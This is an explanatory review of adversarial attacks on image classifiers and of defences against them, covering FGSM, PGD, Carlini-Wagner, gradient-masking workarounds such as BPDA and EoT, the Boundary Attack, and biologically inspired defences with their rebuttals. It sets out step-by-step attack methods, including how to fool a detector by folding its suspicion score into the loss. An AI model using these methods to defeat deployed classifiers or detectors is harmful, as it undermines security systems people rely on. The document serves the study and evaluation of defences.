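# Biologically inspired defences against adversarial examples, and SafetyNet's rejection of adversarial inputs

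## What is an adversarial example, and how is a defence tested?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that label pictures. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) gives a typical case in which VGG-19, a widely used network, correctly labels a photograph "tiger cat" but labels it "bus" after a small change to the pixel values. A person often cannot tell the two versions apart.

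*Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) dates the study of such attacks to 2004, before modern neural networks, when researchers got spam past linear filters by editing the emails. Christian Szegedy and colleagues coined the name "adversarial example" about ten years later, when they found that deep networks fail under surprisingly small changes to their input. The finding matters for security, since a car's vision system has to read a stop sign correctly even if someone has tampered with it. It also shows a gap between human and machine vision, which Brendel and colleagues suggest could guide the design of more human-like networks.

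Some defences use networks modelled on biological neurons or on the visual system. Others leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector, which labels each input natural or adversarial so that the system can reject the adversarial ones. SafetyNet (2017) is a detector that reads the classifier's internal activations. With either approach, it is hard to tell whether the defence works, because an attack may fail only because it is weak.

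### Networks, bounds and attackers

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, adds a constant and passes the result through a simple non-linear function. The output is the unit's activation for that input. The last layer produces one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the network's answer is the class with the highest probability.

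For an image $x$ with true label $y$, an adversarial example is an image $x'$ that is close to $x$ but that the network assigns to a class other than $y$. Researchers define "close" by choosing a norm to measure the change and a perturbation bound, $\varepsilon$ (epsilon), which is the largest change an attacker may make. Carlini and Wagner (2016) describe the three common norms in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. The L0 norm counts the pixels that differ. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an attacker under an L-infinity bound may change every pixel by up to $\varepsilon$.

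A common bound for small colour images is 8/255 in L-infinity. Each pixel value has 256 possible levels, so it may move by up to eight levels, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. A change this small in L-infinity can be large in L2. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 colour pictures in ten classes, has 3,072 pixel values, and moving all of them by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.74. Robustness figures in different norms are therefore not comparable. Carlini and Wagner add that no norm matches human perception perfectly.

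Testers also have to state what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, which may be probabilities or just a label. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge of the model. The attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it is meant to defeat. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) argue that any convincing test should give the attacker at least knowledge of the architecture and training algorithm, and the ability to query the model. They also reject artificial limits on computing time, because a defence is no more robust if an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one.

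### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that needs only a weighted sum. Suppose a classifier computes a score $w^\top x$, multiplying each pixel $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adding up the results. An attacker adds $\varepsilon$ to every pixel with a positive weight and subtracts $\varepsilon$ from every pixel with a negative one. Every pixel now pushes the score the same way, and the total change is

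$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, n,$$

where $n$ is the number of pixels and $m$ the average size of a weight. Images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. With weights of size 0.05 and a change of 0.1 per pixel, the score moves by 0.1 × 0.05 × 784 = 3.92. In a two-class logistic model, that is enough to go from 88 per cent confidence in one class to 88 per cent confidence in the other.

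Random noise of the same size changes the score far less. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.1 at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical change in the score is 0.05 × 0.1 × √784 = 0.14. The chosen change moves the score 28 times as far, and this ratio grows with the square root of the number of pixels. Good performance on noisy images is therefore poor evidence that a model resists attack. Goodfellow and colleagues applied this kind of chosen change to a linear model that separates threes from sevens, and its error rate rose from 1.6 per cent to 99 per cent at $\varepsilon = 0.25$.

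Goodfellow and colleagues also claimed that deep networks fail for the same reason, because designers choose nearly linear units that are easy to train. This claim has held up less well. If a network were linear around an input, the input and its adversarial version would lie in the same linear region of the network's function. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie in different regions, and that the network is significantly more non-linear along the adversarial direction than along a random one. The arithmetic still shows that many tiny changes can add up to a large one, but it does not show that a less linear network would be safe. They nevertheless thought more non-linear models were promising, and several later defences took that approach.

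### Three standard attacks

For a deep network the attacker has to work out which way to push each pixel. Training relies on a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is large when the network with weights $\theta$ gives the right label $y$ a low probability. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes how the loss changes with each weight, can equally compute how it changes with each pixel. That list of slopes is the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step along its sign:

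$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Every pixel moves by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. Implementations then clip the values to the range a real image can have (*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, 2019). At $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, this single step made a maxout network (a deep network of the period) misclassify 89.4 per cent of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. The digits are almost pure black and white, and people can still read them after this change.

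One step is crude, because the gradient at the starting point may be a bad guide to the loss further away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x^t} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

The symbol $\Pi_\varepsilon$ stands for projection, which returns the image to the permitted region. Under an L-infinity bound, this means clipping each pixel's change to the bound. For example, if five steps of 2/255 move a pixel 10/255 from its original value and the bound is 8/255, the attack reduces the change to 8/255. Attackers usually start from a random point inside the region and run the whole procedure several times. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for defences.

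Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made the case for relying on PGD in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at widely separated points, but the final losses were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but allowed that isolated points with much higher loss might exist where following gradients would not reach them.

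The same work turned PGD into a defence. Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples generated against it, and Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the change $\delta$ that gives the highest loss. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the altered inputs the attack finds. Their best networks kept more than 89 per cent accuracy on MNIST and 46 per cent on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried.

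Carlini and Wagner posed the attacker's problem differently. Their L2 attack looks for the smallest change that succeeds, where FGSM and PGD look for the highest loss within a fixed bound. It minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(x+\delta), \qquad \ell(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x') + \kappa,\; 0\Big),$$

where $Z_i$ is the logit of class $i$, $t$ is the class the attacker wants and $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. The loss $\ell$ appears here in the form given in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018). Suppose the highest logit is 9, the target's logit is 4 and $\kappa$ is zero. Then $\ell$ is 5, and it falls to zero once the target's logit catches up with every other. With $\kappa = 10$ the target has to lead by 10 before the loss stops pushing, so the attacker gets an example that the network misclassifies with high confidence. A binary search over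 $c$ then finds the smallest change that works.

Using logits keeps an attack from stalling when the network is almost certain of its answer. The softmax probability is then so close to one that its slope nearly vanishes, while the logits still have a usable slope. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on another network's softened outputs, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95 per cent to 0.5 per cent, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded against it every time.

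### Correcting the label or rejecting the input

Adversarial training is meant to make a model classify adversarial examples correctly, so a natural measure of its success is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs still classified correctly under the strongest attack tried within the bound. This is an upper estimate, because further attacks can lower it but not raise it.

A detector needs different measures because it can fail in two ways. Its detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs it rejects, and its false-rejection rate is the share of natural inputs it rejects. Most detectors compute a suspicion score and reject anything above a threshold, so lowering the threshold raises both rates. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-rejection rate as the threshold changes. The area under the curve summarises it in one number. This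 is 0.5 for a detector that guesses at random, whose curve is a straight diagonal, and 1 for a perfect detector, which can reach full detection with no false rejections.

That number can make a detector look better than it is. Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of adversarial inputs and rejects 5 per cent of natural ones, and 10 inputs in 10,000 are adversarial. It rejects nine or ten of the attacks along with about 500 harmless images. The curve also depends on the attacks used to produce it. An attacker who knows about the detector can add its suspicion score to the loss and search for an image that fools the classifier and keeps the score below the threshold. Carlini and Wagner defeated ten published detectors in 2017, and a detection rate measured on attacks made without the detector in mind is little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who knows about it.

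### Gradient masking and the ways around it

FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack all rely on a model's gradients to find adversarial examples. Gradient masking occurs when those gradients no longer point towards nearby adversarial examples, although such examples exist. For example, a classifier might first round every pixel to one of sixteen levels. The slope of the rounding function is zero almost everywhere, so the gradient for the whole system is zero as well. FGSM then adds nothing to the image and the test records a perfect defence, even though a change that moves enough pixels to a different level would still flip the label.

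A smooth function can have nearly the same effect. The sigmoid, an S-shaped curve common in older networks, has a slope of about two billionths when its input is 20. Units in such flat stretches are called "saturated", and they give an attacker very little gradient to follow. Brendel and colleagues listed both the saturated units proposed by Nayebi and Ganguli and SafetyNet, the non-differentiable classifier of Lu and colleagues, among the simple ways to mask gradients.

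Athalye and colleagues divide the problem into three types by cause, each with its own remedy. "Shattered" gradients are missing or wrong, as in the rounding example. "Stochastic" gradients come from defences that act randomly. "Vanishing or exploding" gradients shrink to nothing or grow without limit because the computation is so long.

For shattered gradients they use a smooth stand-in, under the name Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). With the rounding classifier it works like this:

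1. Run the image forward through the real system, rounding included, and record the loss.
2. Work backwards through the classifier in the usual way, as far as the rounded image.
3. At the rounding step, where the true slope is zero, use the slope of a smooth function with nearly the same output. Rounding barely changes the image, so the identity function will do, and its slope is one.
4. Take a PGD step with the resulting gradient and repeat.

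The gradient is slightly wrong at each step, so the attack may need more steps. The attack must still use the real function on the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in in both directions, the attack became many times weaker against one defence and failed completely against another.

Random defences call for expectation over transformation (EoT). If a network adds fresh noise on every run, one gradient reflects that particular noise as much as the image. The attacker runs the same image through the network $T$ times, with noise $z_1, \dots, z_T$, and averages:

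$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} \nabla_x L\big(f(x, z_j), y\big).$$

Averaging the gradient over $T$ runs tends to cancel the random parts and leave the shared direction. If the runs are independent, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so 25 runs cut it to a fifth. When the obstacle is a long computation that repairs the image before classifying it, Athalye and colleagues search over a new variable $z$ and build the image as $x = h(z)$, choosing $h$ so that the repair leaves $h(z)$ unchanged. The gradient then does not need to pass through the repair.

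An attacker can also train a substitute model, a differentiable copy of the defended model, and attack that instead. The attacker sends the defended model a set of inputs, records its outputs and trains an ordinary network to reproduce them, then runs PGD on that network and submits the resulting adversarial examples to the defended model. This works because adversarial examples often transfer between models. Brendel and colleagues cite success rates of up to 100 per cent in certain settings for examples made on several substitutes at once. They add that substitutes trained on artificial queries had worked on MNIST, but that nobody had yet shown that the method scaled to more varied images.

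Their own Boundary Attack needs neither gradients nor a copy. It uses only the model's final decision.

1. Start from an image that the model already gets wrong, such as random pixels. For a targeted attack, start from a real image of the target class.
2. Take a small random step sideways, keeping the same distance from the original image, and ask the model for its label.
3. If the label is still wrong, take a small step towards the original and ask again.
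4. Keep the new image if the label is still wrong. Otherwise go back to the previous one.
5. Adjust the step sizes so that about half of the sideways steps succeed, and stop when steps towards the original become vanishingly small.

The Boundary Attack moves an image along the border between right and wrong labels until it is close to the original picture. On CIFAR-10 it reached a median squared change per pixel value of 5.6 × 10⁻⁶, against 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ for Carlini and Wagner's attack. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner's attack made the smaller change, at 2.2 × 10⁻³ against 3.6 × 10⁻³. So an attacker who sees only labels can do about as well as one with the full gradient, but needs many queries. Flat or missing gradients don't protect against the Boundary Attack, which also broke defensive distillation.

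### What the techniques did to published defences

Athalye and colleagues tried their attacks on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed, without a mathematical proof, that their defences were robust against white-box attackers. Seven of the defences relied on unusable gradients. The attacks defeated six of these completely and one in part, within the bounds the original papers set.

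| Defence | What hid the gradient | Data and bound | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Pixels recoded as strings of 0s and 1s | CIFAR-10, 0.031 L-infinity | 0% |
| Input transformations | Non-differentiable, partly random image repair | ImageNet, 0.005 L2 (normalised) | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | Classed as shattered gradients | CIFAR-10, 0.031 L-infinity | 5% |
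| Stochastic activation pruning | Randomly dropped units | CIFAR-10, 0.031 L-infinity | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Random changes to the input | ImageNet, 0.031 L-infinity | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Long repair by a generative model | CIFAR-10, 0.031 L-infinity | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Long repair by a generative model | MNIST, 0.005 L2 (normalised) | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Nothing found | CIFAR-10, 0.031 L-infinity | 47% |
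| Cascade adversarial training | Nothing found | CIFAR-10, 0.015 L-infinity | 15% |

Thermometer encoding was designed to break the linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. It appeared to keep 50 per cent accuracy under attack on its own, and 80 per cent with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding's sharp jumps with ramps on the backward pass and reduced the 50 per cent to zero. The version with adversarial training, which had been trained against an attack that the encoding weakened, fell to 30 per cent, below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

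Random resizing and padding kept 32.8 per cent accuracy under its designers' strongest attack, and the designers dismissed a fuller attack as computationally impossible. EoT reduced accuracy to zero. Athalye and colleagues defeated the detector in the table without an adaptive attack. They made high-confidence adversarial examples against the classifier alone, and the detector missed them.

The two methods that kept their claimed accuracy both use adversarial training, which does not hide the model's gradients. Athalye and colleagues note, however, that adversarial training was hard to run at the scale of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, and that training against L-infinity changes gives only limited protection against changes measured by other norms.

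### Checklists, benchmarks and what they miss

The same study lists five signs of masked gradients:

- One-step attacks beat iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks beat white-box ones.
- An attack with no bound on the change still fails on some images.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger bound does not raise the attack's success rate.

Each of these signs contradicts something that must be true if the attacks are working properly. For example, a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so it should never do worse. But when thermometer encoding's designers tested it, a black-box attack using examples transferred from another model cut the defended model's accuracy to 67 per cent, while the white-box attack left it at 80 per cent.

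A defence can show none of the five signs and still be unsound, though many later papers treated their absence as proof of soundness. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample, parametric noise injection, which adds random noise to a network's weights or activations and learns during training how much to add. According to the paper that introduced it, this defence shows none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, with and without the noise, on 100 ImageNet classes with a bound of 4/255. Under ordinary PGD, the plain network kept 50.9 per cent accuracy and a version with noise in its weights kept 60.6 per cent. When the attack averaged its gradients over 25 runs, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.5 per cent, below that of the plain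 network.

The pattern held for all the noise variants they tried, at two bounds and on a second type of network, a transformer called DeiT-S. The strength of the attack also mattered. On DeiT-S, the noise still helped slightly against one-step FGSM with averaged gradients, and this benefit disappeared only under PGD with averaging. Mild noise plausibly passes the checklist because it blurs the gradient without destroying it. Iterative attacks still beat one-step attacks and larger bounds still help the attacker, so every comparison comes out in the expected order even though all the gradient attacks are weaker than they should be. Athalye and colleagues had warned that their list might not cover every case. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EoT to the test, but concede that some masking could escape that too.

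A defence's designers can also choose to test it only against weak attacks, a problem that standardised attacks address. AutoAttack runs a fixed set of four attacks in sequence: two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, an attack called FAB that looks for the smallest successful change, and Square Attack, which uses the model's scores but no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defences by robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with 8/255 as the reference L-infinity bound on CIFAR-10.

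In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) used 30 robust models to examine how far such rankings can be trusted. Accuracy falls at different rates for different models as the bound grows, so the ranking depends on the bound used. Under the L2 norm, raising the bound above the leaderboard's value moved 17 CIFAR-10 defences by at least five places. AutoAttack itself performed well under L-infinity. On the 13 models held back for testing, it reached between 98 and 100 per cent of the best result from a large pool of attacks.

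Those 30 models are robust classifiers, mostly produced by adversarial training, and PGD-type attacks work best on such models. AutoAttack's fixed settings keep comparisons fair, but they also prevent it from adapting to each defence. It has no substitute for a particular non-differentiable layer and no term for a detector's suspicion score, so a defence that uses such a layer or a detector also needs an attack designed for it. In Athalye and colleagues' 2018 tests, adversarial training kept 47 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. That figure is a minimum for comparison with later claims and is not the current record.

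## Can saturated units modelled on dendrites protect a network?

The linear account of adversarial examples depends on a single unit adding up hundreds of inputs, but a biological neuron may not work that way. It receives most of its inputs on branched extensions called dendrites. Many dendrites are "active", meaning that a branch responds weakly until enough inputs arrive together, then produces a strong local response that further input barely increases. Each branch behaves roughly like a switch, which limits how many inputs the neuron sums linearly. In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (March 2017), Nayebi and Ganguli proposed that artificial networks with similarly switch-like units would resist attack, because small changes to the input would not accumulate.

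If a branch has 20 inputs with weights of size 0.05, and an attacker changes each input by 0.1 in the worst direction, the branch's total changes by 0.1. If that total was more than 0.1 from the branch's switching point, the rest of the cell receives almost the same signal as before. By comparison, the 784-input sum in Goodfellow and colleagues' example changed by 3.92.

Nayebi and Ganguli, however, used standard networks rather than models of dendrites, and trained the units to stay in the flat parts of their response curves. These units had the switch-like response of a dendrite but not its small group of inputs. In a fully connected network, each unit in the first layer still sums every pixel.

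### The saturation penalty

They added a term to the ordinary training loss $L$ that charges each unit for being away from a flat part of its curve:

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \sum_{l}\sum_{i} \phi_c\big(h_i^{l}\big).$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the weighted sum that enters unit $i$ of layer $l$, $\phi$ is the unit's response curve, $\phi_c$ is the penalty and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to classification accuracy.

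The penalty takes a different form for each kind of unit. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), the most common kind in modern networks, outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive input through unchanged. Its penalty is the distance from the input to the flat region below zero, $\phi_c(h) = \max(h, 0)$. An input of 3 gives a penalty of 3 and an input of −3 gives none, so the penalty pushes ReLU units towards an output of zero. A sigmoid unit flattens out at both ends but never becomes completely flat, so its penalty is the size of the slope, $\phi_c(h) = |\phi'(h)|$. The slope is 0.25 at an input of zero and about 0.007 at an input of 5, so the penalty pushes sigmoid units towards outputs near 0 or 1.

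Nayebi and Ganguli raised $\lambda$ gradually during training. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the slope of every unit it passes through, so a network whose units saturated at the start would have little gradient to learn from.

### Results on MNIST

They tested the networks on MNIST digits with FGSM, the one-step gradient attack, at $\varepsilon = 0.25$. The saturated sigmoid network classified 94.43 per cent of the adversarial images correctly. The same kind of network got none right without a defence and 81.71 per cent right with adversarial training. The saturated network did better even though it had never seen an adversarial example in training.

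Nayebi and Ganguli also tried stronger attacks that aimed for a particular wrong label. One used Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size. It fooled the undefended network, usually in fewer than ten iterations. Against the saturated network, it failed for several pairs of digits, including an attempt to turn a 3 into a 7, even in a run of 30 million iterations. They then used L-BFGS, which also estimates the curvature of the loss. This always fooled the undefended network, usually within one or two iterations, but in most cases it failed to fool the saturated network in 1,000 iterations. When they started from the images the saturated network was most confident about, only five attacks succeeded.

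These attacks had no fixed bound on the change, so their failure is one of the signs of masked gradients that Athalye and colleagues later listed. An attacker who may change an image without limit can always replace a 3 with a picture of a 7. In their own experiments, Nayebi and Ganguli blended the network's most confident 3 into its most confident 7 in a straight line, pixel by pixel, and the predicted label changed along the way. An image labelled 7 was therefore easy to reach, but the optimiser could not find one.

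### What saturation changed inside the networks

Nayebi and Ganguli looked for reasons why the networks might be robust, and found three differences from ordinary networks.

The weights had heavier tails, meaning that most were close to zero and a few were very large. The standard measure of this is kurtosis, and the strengths of connections in the brain also have high kurtosis. To see why heavy tails could help, consider a linear classifier that compares an image with two prototypes, $w_1$ and $w_2$, which are at right angles to each other. If the image is exactly $w_1$, the smallest L-infinity change that flips the label is

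$$\varepsilon_{\min} = \frac{\|w_1\|_2^2}{\|w_2 - w_1\|_1}.$$

The numerator is the squared length of the first prototype. The denominator is the sum of the absolute differences between the two prototypes, which is how much the attacker gains per unit of $\varepsilon$. If the prototypes have length 1 and 10,000 entries, each of size 0.01, the denominator is 100 and the attacker needs a change of 0.01 per pixel. If each prototype instead has only 100 nonzero entries, each of size 0.1, and these don't overlap with the other's, the denominator is 20 and the attacker needs 0.05 per pixel.

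Nayebi and Ganguli tested the idea with random vectors of 20,000 entries, measuring the required change relative to the typical size of an entry. The required change was almost 40 per cent larger for heavy-tailed vectors than for normally distributed ones. It was as much as 300 per cent larger for vectors drawn from the weights of a saturated network than for vectors drawn from the same layer of an ordinary network. This mechanism increases the distance to the nearest adversarial example, so it does not depend on hiding a gradient. But the calculation covers only a linear classifier with two random prototypes, and the gain is specific to the L-infinity norm. Under L2, the required change depends on the length of $w_2 - w_1$, which heavy tails leave unchanged.

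The second difference was in how the networks grouped images. Nayebi and Ganguli took 100 test images of each digit and measured the distance between every pair's activations. Both kinds of network placed images of the same digit close together, but the saturated network placed different digits much further apart, and the gap widened in deeper layers. They argued that an attacker would have to change an image more to move it from one cluster to another. However, the distances come from natural images and are weak evidence of how far the pixels have to move. When units are nearly all on or off, an image can stay in its cluster for most of the way to the class boundary and then jump to another cluster.

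They also measured how quickly the output probabilities change as an image moves through pixel space. The measure combines the network's Jacobian $J$, the table of slopes of each logit with respect to each pixel, with the Fisher information of the probabilities $p_i$:

$$dl^2 = dx^\top J^\top G J\, dx, \qquad G_{ij} = p_i\,\delta_{ij} - p_i\,p_j,$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. A small $dl$ means that a step $dx$ hardly alters the output. Along the straight-line blends, $dl$ varied smoothly in ordinary networks. In saturated ones it stayed near zero and rose to a sharp peak where the label changed. At these peaks an ordinary network became sensitive to several directions in pixel space, and a saturated network to only one.

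An attacker needs only one direction, so the smaller number is weak reassurance. The flatness is even less reassuring, because making a network more confident is enough to flatten its output by this measure. With two classes at probability 0.5 each, the diagonal entries of $G$ are 0.25, but when one class has probability 0.9999 they are about 0.0001. Multiplying all the logits by ten would make the network more confident without changing the label of any image, so every adversarial example would still be adversarial. Nayebi and Ganguli wrote that flatness would make it hard for gradient-based attackers to move through the input space, which would make adversarial examples harder to find but would not show that there are none.

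### Brendel and Bethge's reply

Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge responded in April 2017. They trained their own saturated networks and found that over 98 per cent of the gradient's elements were exactly zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM changed fewer than 16 of an image's 784 pixels on average.

The zeros come from rounding in the computer's arithmetic. The slope of a sigmoid unit with output $s$ is $s(1-s)$. At an input of 40, the true output is below 1 by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. Single-precision arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits and double precision about sixteen, so both round the output to exactly 1. The true slope is positive, but the computed slope is 1 × 0 = 0, so the unit contributes nothing to the computed gradient.

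Reducing the unit's gain, the factor that multiplies its input, to a quarter lowers the input from 40 to 10. The output is then 0.99995, so the unit is still almost fully on. Its computed slope is only about 0.000045, but FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, not its size. An attacker can use the gradient from the network with reduced gain to make an adversarial image, then submit that image to the original network.

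Higher gain does not make such a unit harder to switch off, either. Suppose the unit with input 10 has 784 weights of size 0.05. An attacker with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ can lower its input by 0.25 × 0.05 × 784 = 9.8, which is 98 per cent of the distance to its switching point at zero. Quadrupling the gain raises the input to 40, but it also quadruples the weights, so the same attack lowers the input by 39.2, again 98 per cent of the distance. A dendrite with few inputs would limit the total change an attacker can make, unlike a saturated unit that sums all the pixels.

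Units that are off can also lose the gradient. At an input of −40, the slope is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, which a computer can represent. If the path back to the pixels passes through three such units, the product of their slopes is about 10⁻⁵², which is below the smallest positive number in single precision, so it again rounds to zero. In a ReLU network, the softmax output can also round to exactly 1, which removes the gradient of the loss. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) classes defensive distillation as another case of numerically vanishing gradients.

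Brendel and Bethge stabilised the gradient calculation and ran FGSM again:

| Replicated network | Accuracy under ordinary FGSM | Accuracy under FGSM with stabilised gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU | 98.0% | 8.4% |

The defence therefore failed against the simple attack it had appeared to stop, and breaking it required no iterative search or substitute model. If the replicated networks also had the heavy-tailed weights, those weights gave little protection at this bound.

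Brendel and Bethge did not have the original code, so they attacked replicas of Nayebi and Ganguli's networks. The replicas reproduced the original effect. The sigmoid version kept 96.6 per cent accuracy under ordinary FGSM, slightly more than the 94.43 per cent that Nayebi and Ganguli reported, so it is unlikely that Brendel and Bethge had trained a weaker defence. They were right to claim only that nobody had yet shown the robustness of highly saturated networks to be more than a numerical artefact. Anyone with the original weights could easily test this directly.

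Nayebi and Ganguli do not appear to have published a reply. The bibliographic database dblp lists their paper only as a preprint. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018), a widely used survey, describes the defence under the heading of biologically inspired protection and includes Brendel and Bethge's objection but no rebuttal.

### Later work on dendrites

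The reply concerned saturation, and it leaves open whether a network with actual dendritic branches would do better. *Scalable Dendritic Modeling Advances Expressive and Robust Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (2024) adds such branches to spiking networks, whose units communicate in all-or-nothing pulses, and tests them on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Under FGSM attack, 10 of 12 dendritic designs had lower error than a spiking network without dendrites.

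FGSM is a poor test for spiking networks. A spiking unit either emits a pulse or does not, so its true gradient is zero almost everywhere, and training relies on a smooth approximation. An attack that uses the same approximation may change the input in a poor direction, and FGSM takes only one step, so it cannot correct the error. Given what happened to the saturated networks, a comparison like this needs both iterative and gradient-free attacks before it counts as evidence that dendrites protect a network.

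The idea that dendrites help with random noise has better support. *Impact of dendritic non-linearities on the computational capabilities of neurons* (2024) compares trained model neurons with linear and non-linear dendrites, and finds that those with non-linear dendrites make fewer errors when random noise disturbs their connection strengths. As with noisy images, this benefit may not carry over to adversarial examples.

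### Dense associative memories

Dmitry Krotov and John Hopfield had proposed a related defence, also modelled on human perception, in their January 2017 paper *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs*. An associative memory stores patterns and recalls the one that best matches an incomplete or damaged input. Their version classifies MNIST digits by comparing each image with 2,000 learned patterns. It raises each positive match score to a power $n$ and sets negative ones to zero, then adds up the results for and against each digit.

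The power determines what the network learns. Suppose two patterns match an image with scores of 0.9 and 0.6. At $n = 2$ the better match counts 2.25 times as much, so the decision depends on many patterns. At $n = 30$ it counts about 190,000 times as much, so the decision depends almost entirely on the best match. The stored patterns were features common to several digits at low powers, but most became prototypes that look like whole digits at high powers. Test error on clean images stayed between about 1.4 and 1.8 per cent throughout.

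Krotov and Hopfield made adversarial images by following the gradient towards each network's second-choice label until the label changed. The network with $n = 30$ correctly classified 97 per cent of the images made on networks with $n = 2$ or $3$. Each network misclassified nearly all of its own adversarial images, as the procedure guarantees. Images made at smaller $n$ looked like a digit with added speckle, but those made at $n = 30$ looked like two digits merged, or like one digit with a faint second one on top, and a person might also hesitate over them.

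The 97 per cent figure is therefore evidence that the high-power network resists attacks built on a different kind of model, but it is little evidence of resistance to an attacker who has the network itself. For that attacker, Krotov and Hopfield rely on how the images look, and did not measure how many are still classified correctly within a fixed bound. Still, following the gradients did change the high-power network's labels, which is more than the attacks on saturated networks achieved. It is uncertain whether a better attack would find smaller and less meaningful changes.

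They also suggested using a high-power network as a guard for a more accurate but vulnerable one. The guard would reject any image it was unsure about. They tested this with meaningless images that the low-power ($n = 2$) network labelled with 98.5 per cent confidence on average. The guard's confidence was about 10 per cent, which is chance level for ten digits. The images came from the low-power network, so this too was a test of transfer.

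Akhtar and Mian group the two 2017 proposals together because both replace nearly linear units with strongly non-linear ones. Krotov and Hopfield's results suggest that the non-linearity is not sufficient, since an otherwise ordinary deep network with higher-power units did better than one with ReLU units but worse than the associative memory. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, goes further, saying that claims that these memories are robust have no empirical support. That is too harsh given the transfer results, but fair for an attacker with full access. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026), a recent review, likewise warns against extending the claim to other networks with high-power units.

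Later theory explains why prototypes might help. Thériault and Tantari (2024), in *Dense Hopfield networks in the teacher-student setting*, analysed a memory that has to recover a hidden pattern from noisy examples of it. Their attacker replaces a fraction of the entries in the network's starting pattern with entries from one stored example, to make the network recall that example instead. When the examples closely resemble the hidden pattern, as prototypes do, the attack achieves nothing, because recalling an example is almost the same as recalling the right answer. When the examples resemble it only faintly, the network can settle on a wrong one. For power 4 and one particular level of noise, the largest fraction it can tolerate is

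$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{\alpha^{1/3}}{1 + \alpha^{1/3}},$$

where $\alpha$ is a rescaled count of the training examples. At $\alpha = 1$ the network tolerates the replacement of half the entries, and at $\alpha = 8$ two thirds. Simulations agreed well with the formula. The $\varepsilon^*$ here is a share of entries replaced, so it is not comparable with a bound on pixel values.

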